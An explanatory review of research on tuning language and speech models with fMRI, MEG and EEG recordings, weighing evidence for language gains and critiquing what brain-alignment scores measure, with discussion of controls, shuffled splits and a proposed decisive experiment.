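5. Look for three replacements for the signal: random numbers with a similar distribution, real signals from the wrong sentences, and plain word statistics such as length and frequency. Each removes something different, and a gain that survives only the first may still come from word frequency.
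6. Check that the statistical test compares the signal with those controls and not only with text. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) recommends that researchers show a significant advantage over noise, with confidence intervals and effect sizes, before they claim that a model has learned from EEG.
7. Establish what the model receives during the test. If it needs the signal, the signal has not taught it anything lasting, and if it receives the correct previous words, its score says little about the recording.
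8. Look for results on other readers and on text that nobody read in the laboratory.

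## Does training on fMRI recordings improve language ability?

Some fMRI studies used controls that most of the EEG studies lacked, and several of these still found gains. The gains are clearest in small models that learn from speech. Results conflict for models that learn from text, and the experiment with the most thorough controls found no improvement in grammar.

### How brain-tuning works

The procedure is easiest to follow for a model that takes in sound. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Omer Moussa and Mariya Toneva tuned models with 90 million parameters on recordings of people listening to Moth Radio Hour stories:

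1. They cut the audio into two-second pieces, one for each fMRI image, and attached the eight seconds of sound before each piece.
2. The speech model converted each ten-second clip into lists of 768 numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds, and a pooling step averaged these into a single list.
3. A new linear layer, the prediction head, turned that list into one value for each voxel. They used about 30,000 voxels, so the head had 768 × 30,000 ≈ 23 million weights, a quarter as many as the speech model itself.
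4. The loss was the average squared difference between the predicted and the recorded values.
5. Training adjusted the head and the model's twelve transformer layers to reduce the loss. The first part of the model, which prepares the raw sound for those layers, stayed fixed.
6. Training ended when the loss on two stories set aside for checking stopped falling.

The extra eight seconds allow for the slow blood response. A word spoken at second 35 falls within the clips for the images at seconds 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44, and the response to that word peaks at about second 41. For text, Schwartz and colleagues allowed for this delay by giving BERT the last 20 words before each image.

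Changing all of a model's parameters on a small fMRI dataset can damage what it learned before. Many recent studies therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables, giving W + AB. For a 768 × 768 table at rank 8, A is 768 × 8 and B is 8 × 768, so training changes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Moussa and Toneva found no improvement from a higher rank or from tuning every parameter.

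Text models often keep word prediction as a second objective when they are trained on brain recordings. Merlin and Toneva, for example, use the combined loss L = w_lm L_lm + w_ba L_ba, with a weight of 0.1 for word prediction and 10 for the match to the recordings. A rise of 0.01 in the average correlation with the recordings lowers L by 0.1, which is enough to offset a rise of 1 in the word-prediction error. When that error rises by 1, the model gives the right word only 37 per cent of its former probability. Training could therefore make word prediction much worse in return for a slightly closer match to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva had to check word prediction afterwards.

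The head is usually attached to the last layer, so the brain-prediction error can change every layer. An objective attached to a middle layer directly changes only that layer and earlier ones.

### Early results with text models

Toneva and Wehbe modified BERT, and its grammar scores improved. They describe this as a transfer of knowledge from the brain, but BERT had learned its grammar from text, and the recordings only helped to choose the modification. A researcher could have found the same modification by trying it on the grammar test directly.

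Choosing a model by how well it matches brain recordings can also favor one with worse grammar. Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and measured how well the resulting representations matched brain images. Training BERT to fill in missing words in scrambled text improved the match. During that training, BERT steadily lost much of its grammatical information, as measured by a test of what it encoded about sentence structure.

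Schwartz and colleagues tuned BERT on MEG as well as fMRI. For each content word, the model had to predict the readings of 306 MEG sensors at 20 moments, or 6,120 values. The MEG prediction head received the word's length and frequency directly, so training put less pressure on BERT itself to learn them from the recordings. None of the gaze and EEG studies that lacked a word-statistics control took this precaution.

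Two of the tuned models were tested on the GLUE language tests, one tuned on MEG and the other on both MEG and fMRI.

| GLUE test | Untuned BERT | MEG | MEG and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 57.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Is the film review positive? | 93.0 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 89.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 61.0 | 65.4 | 62.0 |
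| How similar are the two sentences? (Pearson) | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

The MEG model beat untuned BERT on 11 of the 13 scores in the full results and the joint model did so on nine, mostly by less than a point. The largest gain, on RTE, is 4.4 points, but that test has only 277 pairs in its development set, so the gain is about 12 pairs. The gain on matching questions to answers is too large to be sampling error on a test with thousands of items. It could still come from a difference in set-up, because the researchers took untuned BERT's scores from published results instead of running the model themselves. They also had no shuffled control. They concluded only that the tuning "may or may not be helping" and does no harm.

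In 2025 Anuja Negi and colleagues returned to text, tuning language models on fMRI recordings of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese. They reported that the tuned models beat untuned ones on most downstream tasks in several languages, including some the readers did not know well. This is consistent with the readers' brains responding more to meaning than to the wording of either language. But any extra training may improve a model, so the gain needs to be checked against a shuffled control.

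### Gains in speech models

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva made the strongest case for brain-tuning, using three speech models of about 90 million parameters each. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had learned to fill in hidden pieces of about 960 hours of audio. Whisper had learned to transcribe from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, and the researchers used only its encoder, the half that processes the sound. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each of eight listeners, with 6.4 hours of fMRI recordings per person, less than 0.7 per cent of the length of the audio that Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT were first trained on.

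For two of the models, the brain score in language regions rose by about 30 per cent on a story outside the training set. Whisper's did not rise significantly. The researchers then tested the models on six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Change after brain-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Transcribe a sentence | Up to 12% better |
| Sentence type | Say which of three sets of test sentences a recording belongs to | 20–23% better |
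| Sequence understanding | Choose one of 46 actions, such as setting an alarm | Nearly doubled for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT |
| Speech sounds | Say which of 39 sounds occur in a clip | 6% better |
| Word identity | Say which of 35 words someone spoke | 3% better, 17% for Whisper |
| Emotion | Choose one of six emotions | Slightly better for one model, slightly worse for two |

They used two controls. In one, they rearranged blocks of the fMRI recordings, which breaks the link to the audio but keeps the slow changes in the signal within each block. Models tuned on these recordings generally did worse than both the brain-tuned and the untuned models. This shows that the gains do not come from just any fMRI signal, but a control that damages the model is easy to beat. In the other control, they replaced the recordings with representations from Whisper Medium, a speech model about nine times as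 large. The resulting models were noticeably better at speech recognition but otherwise no better than before tuning.

The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because of how the researchers averaged the scores. For every task except speech recognition, they trained a simple classifier on each of the model's layers and reported the mean over layers. Suppose a model has two layers that score 0.2 and 0.8, and tuning raises the first to 0.6. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but a developer who uses only the better layer gains nothing. Tuning might have spread useful information to more layers without adding any. This problem doesn't apply to speech recognition, because there the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

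Sequence understanding depends on meaning more than the other tests do, because a model has to connect "wake me up at eight o'clock" with setting an alarm. The large gain on this test is the paper's best evidence for the semantic understanding claimed in its title. The sentence-type test is a much odder measure. Phoneticians designed its three sets of sentences to cover dialects, combinations of sounds and natural variety, so a model can do well on it by detecting how a sentence sounds.

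Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, obtained similar results with LoRA. After they tuned a speech model on one listener's recordings, it better predicted the brain activity of both that listener and another person. Merlin and Toneva cite both this work and that of Moussa and colleagues as evidence that brain-tuning improves performance on tests of meaning.

### Recordings from several listeners

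*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* and the two studies before it built a separate model for each person. In the work described at the start of this section, Moussa and Toneva instead trained one model on recordings from three people, who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. Brains differ in size and shape, so they first projected everyone's recordings onto a common map of the brain's surface. The model then predicted each person's response to the same clip in turn, using a shared output head. This worked better than predicting an average response, perhaps because averaging discards useful information specific to each person.

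They tested the tuned model on people whose recordings weren't used in the tuning. For these listeners, an encoding model based on the tuned speech model needed about a fifth of the data to reach the untuned model's best brain score. With all the data, scores were up to 50 per cent higher. Models tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as the shared model. The shared model also improved predictions for 16 people from another laboratory's experiment, who had listened to a 56-minute work of fiction. This is good evidence that tuning captures something people's brains have in common.

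The evidence about language ability is much weaker. The study has only two downstream tasks, on speech sounds and sentence type, and does not test sequence understanding. On both tasks, the tuned models did at least as well as the untuned ones and improved with more hours of recordings.

As another baseline, Moussa and Toneva tuned the same speech models towards the representations of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, instead of towards fMRI. The Llama-tuned version was ahead on both tasks when there was little tuning data, and the brain-tuned model caught up only when tuned on the full set. Three people had spent about 48 hours in a scanner to provide that set, whereas a developer can run a text model over story transcripts in a few hours. The fMRI recordings were the better target for predicting brain activity, where the Llama-tuned version levelled off below the brain-tuned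 one.

Moussa and Toneva also tested a model that had only continued its original training on the story audio. Its brain scores did not improve, so exposure to the stories alone does not explain the higher scores. They report this control only for brain scores, not for the language tasks. Their next paper, *RABBiT* (2026), moves further towards neuroscience and describes a brain-tuned model for predicting how new people will respond to speech.

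### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva reasoned that if a match with the brain helps a model with language, removing the match should hurt its performance. They removed the match by gradient reversal, a technique other researchers had developed to delete chosen information from a network.

As in brain-tuning, a head predicts voxels from the language model's representations, and training improves the head in the usual way. A reversal layer between the model and the head passes the representations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back, so each step makes the representations less useful to the head.

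Adding a head with its own setting, h = 1, to the toy model with w = 0.5 shows how gradient reversal differs from ordinary brain-tuning. The prediction is now 2hw = 1, the recorded value is still 3, and the squared error is 4. The gradient is −4 for h and −8 for w. With a step size of 0.05, training moves h to 1.2, which improves the prediction. Ordinary brain-tuning would also move w up to 0.9, but gradient reversal moves it down to 0.1, so the prediction becomes 2 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.24 and the squared error rises to about 7.6. Over many steps, the head adapts to whatever brain signal remains in the representations, and gradient reversal removes that signal from the language model too.

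Merlin and Toneva measured success by the squared correlation. Training to minimize the plain correlation could push it close to −1, and exactly inverted predictions contain as much information as perfect ones. The squared correlation is lowest at zero, where the head can predict nothing.

They kept the word-prediction objective so that the model would not forget its language. The control, which they call the "Brain Preserving" model, used gradient reversal with the fMRI images in the wrong order. Because the scrambled images have no systematic relation to the text, this model kept its match with the brain. They built both versions, along with a brain-tuned model that had no reversal layer, from BERT, a small GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using reading data from the Harry Potter and Moth sets.

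The comparison included a participant's models only if the misaligned model had a significantly lower brain score than the control and predicted words about equally well. For BERT and the Harry Potter data, six of the eight participants met this condition. The rule is sensible, although the models could differ in word prediction even when the difference is not significant.

The language tests came from Holmes, a collection of more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the links between sentences. Each test freezes the model and trains a small classifier on its representations. The classifier might decide whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical, or whether a sentence contains a negation. Merlin and Toneva ran each test six times with different random starts and counted a win for one model over another if the difference was statistically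 significant.

| Model and recordings | Misaligned model against control | Brain-tuned model against control | Brain-tuned model against untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant overall gain |
| BERT, Moth | Worse (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Worse, not quite significant (p = 0.055) | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant overall gain |
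| GPT-2, Moth | No consistent difference | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama 3.2, Harry Potter | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama 3.2, Moth | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.01) |

Removing the match harmed language ability in most settings. The exception was GPT-2 with the Moth recordings, where the removal was also least effective, lowering the brain score significantly for only three of the six participants. Averaged over the six settings, the misaligned models did worse in each of the five areas of language, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The areas harmed also varied by setting. With the Moth recordings, for example, the harm was clearest in grammar and meaning for BERT but in grammar and word forms for Llama.

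Counting wins hides the size of the effects, because a model that is a tenth of a point better on every run of a test can win it as surely as one that is ten points better. The six random starts also vary only the small classifier and the order of its data, not the training of the language model. A p-value below 0.001 in the table therefore means that one model won consistently, but the difference may still be too small to matter in practice.

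### What the harm shows

Merlin and Toneva's main experiment supports the claim that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information needed to do well on language tests. This is narrower than their conclusion that matching the brain is necessary for linguistic competence.

For example, a model has to represent whether a noun is singular or plural to choose the right verb form. A reader's brain has to keep track of this too, so grammatical number may leave a trace in the recordings. If it does, gradient reversal would remove number from the model and cause agreement errors, even though the model had learned number from text and would have learned nothing from the recordings.

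Deleting the information in a language model that helps predict another language model's representations should also harm its language ability. That harm wouldn't show that the first model needed the second to be competent, or that it could learn anything from it. Comparing this deletion with the deletion of brain-predictive information would show whether brain recordings identify unusually important information. Merlin and Toneva's control can't show this because it uses scrambled recordings, which leave nothing to delete.

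The experiment also cannot detect the information that would make recordings worth training on. A recording could teach a model something new only if it contained information the model lacked, but gradient reversal removes only information that the model already shares with the brain.

The brain-tuned models are more relevant, because tuning might strengthen useful information that the model already represents weakly. These models beat the control in all six settings, but the recordings were not the only difference, since only the control went through gradient reversal. Training a model to remove a signal that does not exist may damage it slightly, which would make any model without that treatment look better. The right control would be ordinary brain-tuning towards the scrambled images.

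Brain-tuning GPT-2 on the Harry Potter recordings raised its brain score above the control's for only two of the eight participants, yet the tuned models beat the controls on the language tests (p < 0.001). Either the language result depends on two people's recordings, or the language gains came without a clear improvement in brain prediction.

The comparison with the untuned model avoids this problem, and the tuned models did significantly better in four of the six settings. That is the best evidence in the paper that brain-tuning can help a text model. However, the tuned models had also practised predicting words in the story, so the gain may come from the text. Merlin and Toneva do not report results for a model tuned on the story alone, which would settle this.

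### A test with the missing controls

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, included those controls. Rahbar fine-tuned three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on 627 sentences that people had read in a scanner. There were four versions of each model:

- one trained on the sentences alone;
- one trained also to match the fMRI recordings;
- one trained to match the same recordings assigned to the wrong sentences;
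- one trained to match random numbers.

The brain objective rewarded a model when sentences with similar representations in its sixth layer had also evoked similar brain activity. It used no prediction head. Rahbar then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

Averaged over 20 training runs, the smallest model chose the grammatical sentence 74.5 per cent of the time when trained on real recordings, 74.1 per cent with text only, 74.2 per cent with mismatched recordings and 73.6 per cent with random numbers. None of the differances was significant. The larger models also showed no significant differences, and at 1.4 billion parameters both the mismatched and the random versions scored slightly higher than the version trained on real recordings. The results rule out a gain over text-only training of more than about 1.4 points for the smallest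 model and 2 points for the largest.

All four versions scored lower than the models had before this training (76.9, 86.4 and 88.0 per cent). Training on a few hundred sentences lowered the models' grammar scores by three to six points, more than any gain brain data could have produced.

Rahbar's result does not directly contradict Merlin and Toneva's, because it concerns only grammar and comes from one small dataset, with recordings pooled over people and a different training objective. It is also better evidence about the method than about brain data. Mismatched recordings raised the similarity score nearly as much as real ones, so the models learned very little that was specific to the brain. A better objective might teach them more. Still, this is the only one of the text experiments that compared real recordings with both mismatched recordings and the same text without recordings, and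 it showed no gain.

### Why speech models gain more clearly

The speech models had far more to learn than text models do. At the pace of the Moth stories, 960 hours of audio contain only about ten million words. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had also been trained only to fill in missing sound, which does little to make a model represent what words mean. A text model starts with the words separated and has learned to predict them from long stretches of context.

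When people listen to a story, their brains turn the sound into words and meanings, which the speech model has not learned to do. Their brain activity depends on those words and meanings, so an fMRI recording gives a speech model something like a very blurred transcript. A text model already has the full text, of which the recording is only a blurred copy. This explains why Llama 2's representations were as good a training target for the speech model as the fMRI recordings. Both depend on what was said and not only on how it sounded, and Llama 2's representations are cheaper to obtain and have no measurement noise.

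Whisper fits this explanation less well. It had already been trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, yet brain-tuning still improved it by 17 per cent on word identity. But Moussa and colleagues used only Whisper's encoder, and much of the conversion into words happens in the decoder. Before tuning, the encoder had scored close to chance on several of the tasks, so it had plenty of room to improve.

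If this account is right, the gains in speech models are weak evidence that brain recordings could improve a text model. They show that recordings contain some usable information about words and probably about meaning. A good speech model could get the same information from transcripts, which developers have long used to train speech recognition systems.

### Larger models

Merlin and Toneva saw some of their clearest gains in their largest model, which had about one billion parameters, but Rahbar's largest model, with 1.4 billion, showed none. Nobody appears to have shown that fMRI recordings improve the language ability of a text model larger than these, although researchers have compared brains with an OPT model more than a hundred times bigger.

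Tuning large models on fMRI recordings is now technically feasible. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, used LoRA to tune nine models with 4.7 billion to 104 billion parameters on fMRI recordings of four people watching *Friends*. The models take in video, sound and text together. Tuning raised every model's correlation with brain activity, by 0.032 to 0.066. In the main model, it rose from 0.291 to 0.326, and the gain disappeared when the researchers shifted the recordings in time so that they no longer matched the episodes. When they left one person out of the tuning, 97 per cent of the gain carried over to that person.

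Ying and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted brain activity. They ran no language tests, and one of their analyses suggests that such tests might not show much improvement. They estimated how much the video, sound and text each contributed to the main model's predictions before and after tuning. The contribution of sound rose by 39 per cent, and that of text fell by 17 per cent. The tuned model predicted better mainly because it made better use of what people heard, including tone of voice, music and laughter. This may not apply to a model tuned on brain recordings of people reading, which would have no soundtrack to use.

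Larger models also have less to gain. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model already chose the grammatical sentence 88 per cent of the time before Rahbar tuned it, compared with 77 per cent for the smallest, and today's leading models do better. Small gains on small models tend to disappear when someone trains the same model on more text, which is cheaper than fMRI recordings.

### The decisive experiment

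An experiment to settle the question for text models would start from a strong open model with tens of billions of parameters, tune copies of it on the same stories with the same method, and vary only the training target:

1. no brain objective, only word prediction on the stories;
2. real fMRI recordings of people reading the stories;
3. the same recordings assigned to the wrong passages;
4. artificial recordings made from the model's own representations.

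The fourth target is the most important, and none of the studies above used it. To make it, researchers would fit an encoding model that predicts each person's voxel responses from the untuned language model, apply it to the stories, and add noise until the predictions were as noisy as a real scan. These simulated recordings would contain only the part of the brain's response that the language model can already account for, plus noise. If tuning on them works as well as tuning on real scans, the real scans have merely emphasised information the model already had. If real scans work better, they have added information the model had not learned from text.

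The researchers would need to choose the language tests in advance and include some that go beyond grammar, such as questions about long stories that the untuned model often gets wrong. They would also have to repeat the training several times for each target and each reader, since Rahbar needed 20 runs to narrow the range of possible effects to a couple of points. A real effect should grow with the hours of recording, as brain scores do, while the effect of mismatched recordings should not.

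A partial version of this experiment would take little extra work. Ying and colleagues have already tuned models of up to 104 billion parameters, published their code, and trained another version on recordings shifted out of time with the episodes. Running a standard set of language tests on the untuned, tuned and shifted versions would give the first evidence on language ability at that scale.

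## What a high brain score shows

A higher brain score may not mean that a model processes language more as people do, though many researchers treat it as a sign of this. The regression behind the score uses any information that helps predict the recording, including information that has little to do with language. Ying and colleagues judged their tuned models by brain score alone.

### Neighbouring images resemble each other

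As with the EEG from ZuCo's blocks of sentences, fMRI images taken close together in time resemble each other, because the signal drifts and the blood response is slow. The choice of images for testing an encoding model therefore matters. Several influential studies picked them at random from the whole recording, a method called a shuffled split, so almost every test image had close neighbours among the images used to fit the model.

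Suppose a person reads three passages of four sentences each, and the scanner takes one image per sentence. One voxel gives these values:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A program given only the passage each image belongs to, and not the text, can predict a test image by averaging the other images from the same passage. If the random test images are the third from A, the fourth from B and the third from C, the program predicts 6.3, 1.7 and 3.7. The recorded values are 5, 3 and 5, so the correlation is 0.82. If the researchers hold out the whole of passage C instead, the program has no images from that passage to average. Its best prediction for all four sentences is then 4, the mean of A and B. Because this prediction is constant, it can't follow the voxel's rises and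 falls, so it gets no score.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested a program much like this on the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. It gave each image a list of numbers that didn't depend on the words. Each list resembled those for neighbouring images in the same passage and had nothing in common with those from other passages. With shuffled splits, this program predicted the fMRI recordings of people reading passages better than GPT2-xl. It also accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT2-xl explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in another. On the recordings of people listening to stories, its score was over 100 times GPT2-xl's.

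Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT2-xl best predicted the passage recordings. The early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best when the researchers held out whole passages. The layers' scores under the two methods were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments). On the stories, GPT2-xl did no better than chance when tested on whole stories that the regression had not seen.

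According to Feghhi and colleagues, Schrimpf's and Hosseini's teams were among those that used shuffled splits on the passages. Schrimpf's near-perfect scores and Hosseini's finding that 100 million words of training are enough therefore need checking. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used a stricter test that holds out entire topics. Trained models kept half their score on the passages, so shuffling does not explain the whole match. The researchers, who include Schrimpf, conclude that current models still fall short of the ceiling.

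Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of models, methods and recordings in a follow-up, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They conclude that shuffled splits contributed to influential but spurious findings. They also report that the way researchers extract a model's representations can favour some types of model over others.

Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies avoid these faults. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase writes in *Open reviews* (2025) that the affected results come from one thread of papers. Moussa and colleagues, for example, tested their brain-tuned speech models on a story outside the training set, so shuffling cannot explain their higher brain scores.

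### Length, position and word rate

Even when researchers hold out whole passages, a high brain score can have other uninteresting explanations. Longer sentences give the brain more to process, and brain activity changes over the course of a passage, so sentence length and position predict some of the signal regardless of what the words mean.

Even before training, a language model's representations reflect a sentence's position in the text and its length. GPT-2 adds a particular list of numbers at each position, so sentences in the same position end up with similar representations. One step inside the network also turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average more than zero. When researchers add up the representations of all the words in a sentence, the total therefore grows with each word.

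Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position accounted for 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-xl predicted in one experiment and all of it in the other. This probably explains why Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-xl reached about half of the ceiling with random parameters. Feghhi and colleagues then added simple features one set at a time to see how much of the trained model's score they could explain.

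| Features | Share of GPT2-xl's score explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed representation for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also which sense of a word the context calls for | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A word's position in its sentence alone explained 82 per cent of GPT2-xl's score on the ECoG recordings. Hadidi and colleagues found that positional signals and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) predicted the recordings about as well as trained language models did.

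Fixed word representations are a kind of knowledge about language, so the second row of the table describes a real similarity between model and brain, though a dictionary of word meanings would also have it. GPT2-xl's use of context accounts for at most about 19 per cent of its score in the first experiment and 10 per cent in the second.

The two experiments had only 384 and 243 sentences, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with many hours per person. Results from the podcast recordings made by Goldstein and colleagues suggest the same, since GPT-2 clearly outperformed a fixed table of word representations.

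### Large representations fit more easily

GPT2-xl has 1,600 numbers for each word, about four times as many as there were sentences in the first of those experiments. A regression with that many columns can pick out almost any simple property of the text, and a larger model adds more columns, which complicates comparisons between models. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with model size. But when AlKhamissi and colleagues used only the 128 numbers in each model that responded most selectively to language, size no longer reliably predicted the score.

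The flexibility of the regression can also make it hard to tell which model is right. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements about which of several images was the odd one out. The researchers fitted each model to the judgements and used it to generate artificial ones, then checked whether that model fitted the artificial judgements better than the other 19 did. It did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. If the best-fitting model is often the wrong one even when the right one is among the candidates, a brain score is a weak guide when the right one may be absent.

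The size of a model's representations does not fully explain its brain score. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) still found correlations between models and fMRI recordings after reducing the representations to fewer dimensions. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which they would not be if they came only from size.

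### A much stricter test

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, asked what would happen if a model had to meet several demanding standards at once. A comparison between a model and a set of recordings had to pass four tests:

1. The model's representations predict new recordings better than simple features do, and better than the strongest of eight controls. These include random numbers with the same dimensions and the model's own representations shifted in time so that they no longer match the words.
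2. The model relates to the different parts of the brain in the same pattern as those parts relate to each other.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, harms the prediction of the matching brain responses more than that of others.
4. The match comes close to the match between one brain recording and another.

None of the 146 comparisons met any of the four criteria. Looser criteria would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 196 of the 414 prediction tests beat the simple features, but in each case one of the eight controls did at least as well.

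Jia also tested brain recordings in place of the language model, to check that something could pass. In Brain Treebank, a set of recordings from ten people, recordings from one run passed a version of the second test on all nine summary measures when compared with recordings from another run. When recordings of different people listening to a podcast were compared with each other, they passed on none of the nine.

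Brain Treebank supplied only six of the 146 comparisons. Another 134 came from one MEG dataset, MEG-MASC, which had no such comparison between runs. The analysis could detect word onsets and changes in the loudness of the speech in the MEG recordings, but these are much easier to detect than anything about meaning.

Only 35 of the 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity, which is an even bigger reason for caution. Other researchers have predicted MEG recordings from language models without much difficulty, so the processed data or the analysis may have been too weak to show a match. The six models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Jia accepts that larger models might pass, and that strict controls can remove some real effects of language. The study is most useful for describing what a strong claim would require.

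Vision research has a counterpart to the second test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that the pattern of relations between visual areas is very stable from person to person, but that even the models with the highest scores often fail to reproduce it. Models with similar ordinary scores can differ sharply on this test.

### One story in three languages

Two studies from May 2026 used the same fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers, who each listened to about an hour and a half of *The Little Prince* in their own language. Both studies tested their encoding models on complete scanner runs that were not used to fit the regression.

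In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) predicted activity across the whole brain, mainly with versions of BERT. The predictions were significant in largely the same areas in all three languages, including areas deep in the brain that few such studies examine. The match is therefore unlikely to be specific to English or to one laboratory.

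The researchers then tested several explanations for the match, and none of them fitted well:

- If a model's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the brain, early and late layers should have predicted different areas. The representations changed steadily from layer to layer, but the scores hardly did, and the areas that favoured a given layer differed between languages.
- If context were the main source of the match, BERT should have beaten FastText, a fixed table of word representations. FastText did at least as well in all three languages. BERT's last layer did explain something that its input layer could not, but only in 46 of the 416 brain regions.
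- If prediction were the source, scores should have followed how well each layer predicted words. They did not, and they did not follow a measure of how far each layer compresses information either.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models and brains probably both reflect the statistics and meanings of natural language, which they could do without performing similar computations. Their design made it hard for context to help, because BERT saw only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas Raugel and colleagues had seen gains from longer context, up to about 50 words. Raugel and colleagues also found with MEG that the order of model layers matched the timing of brain responses. That finding is compatible with these results too, because those responses unfold within a second, too fast for fMRI to separate.

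Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared seven models in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*. The two most informative, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same design and size, but LLaMA-2-7B learned from text that was about 90 per cent English and Baichuan2-7B from text that was roughly 55 per cent Chinese. The table gives their scores in the brain's language areas as a share of the noise ceiling, and includes XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, for comparison.

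| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Each of the first two models best predicted the brain activity of people who spoke its main training language. Earlier research could not have shown this because almost all of it was in English.

The result is also good evidence that brain scores reflect more than word rate and position in the story. Those features are the same for every model, so they cannot explain why Baichuan2 is much better than LLaMA-2 at predicting Chinese listeners' brain activity and much worse at predicting English listeners'. What a model has learned about a language evidently affects its score. Part of the gap might be technical, since these models split Chinese words into more pieces than English ones and the researchers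 used only the representation of the last piece.

Despite the paper's title, the type of language also seemed to matter. After adjusting for each language's share of the training text, Guo and colleagues found that scores still fell as a language's grammar differed more from that of the main training language. Their data covered only three languages, each recorded at a different institution, so they present this as a hypothesis to test in studies of ten or more languages.

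A brain score depends heavily on the analysis, as the two studies show. Multilingual BERT scored 0.17 for English listeners in Guo and colleagues' study, but Yang and colleagues report averages of at most 0.04 for any of the brain's large networks. Guo's team looked only at language areas, voxel by voxel, while Yang's team averaged the signal within much larger regions. Comparing raw scores from different papers is therefore of little use.

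### Scores and competence

If brain scores measured understanding, they should rise as a model learns to understand. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with the Pythia models, which Rahbar also used. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout its training on about 300 billion tokens. For each of eight model sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the team compared 34 copies with five sets of brain recordings from the language network.

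They also gave the models two grammar tests, which measure formal competence, and six tests of functional competence. The functional tests covered knowledge of the world, social and physical reasoning, and common sense. The three smallest models did no better than chance on many of these, so the comparison of the two kinds of competence uses the other five models.

Brain scores stayed at the level of an untrained model for roughly the first 128 million tokens of training. They then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off. Grammar scores also levelled off early, at around 4 billion tokens, but functional competence kept improving until the end of training. Brain scores followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence (p < 0.002), as the exportation hypothesis of Casto and colleagues would predict for recordings from the language network.

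This does not show that grammar causes the match. Anything a model learns early and then stops improving at, such as which words tend to occur together, would follow the brain scores in the same way. The brain scores also began to rise before the grammar scores. The researchers suggest this may be because grammar tests count only right and wrong answers and so miss gradual progress.

The finding about functional competence is more secure. A model trained on 8 billion tokens reasons much worse than the same model trained on 300 billion, yet the two have about the same brain score. The score therefore does not reflect most of what a model learns in the last 97 per cent of its training.

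By contrast, Aw and Toneva found that training language models to summarise narratives improved their brain scores on the Harry Potter recordings, and that the improvement was larger for characters' names than for other features of the story. They took this as a sign of deeper understanding. Summarising a book requires keeping track of who did what over many pages, which is closer to functional than to formal competence.

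The two findings may both be right, because they concern different parts of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues concentrated on the language network, while the Harry Potter recordings cover the whole brain, including areas involved in following people and events. But a model that represents names better could also predict brain activity better without understanding the plot any better.

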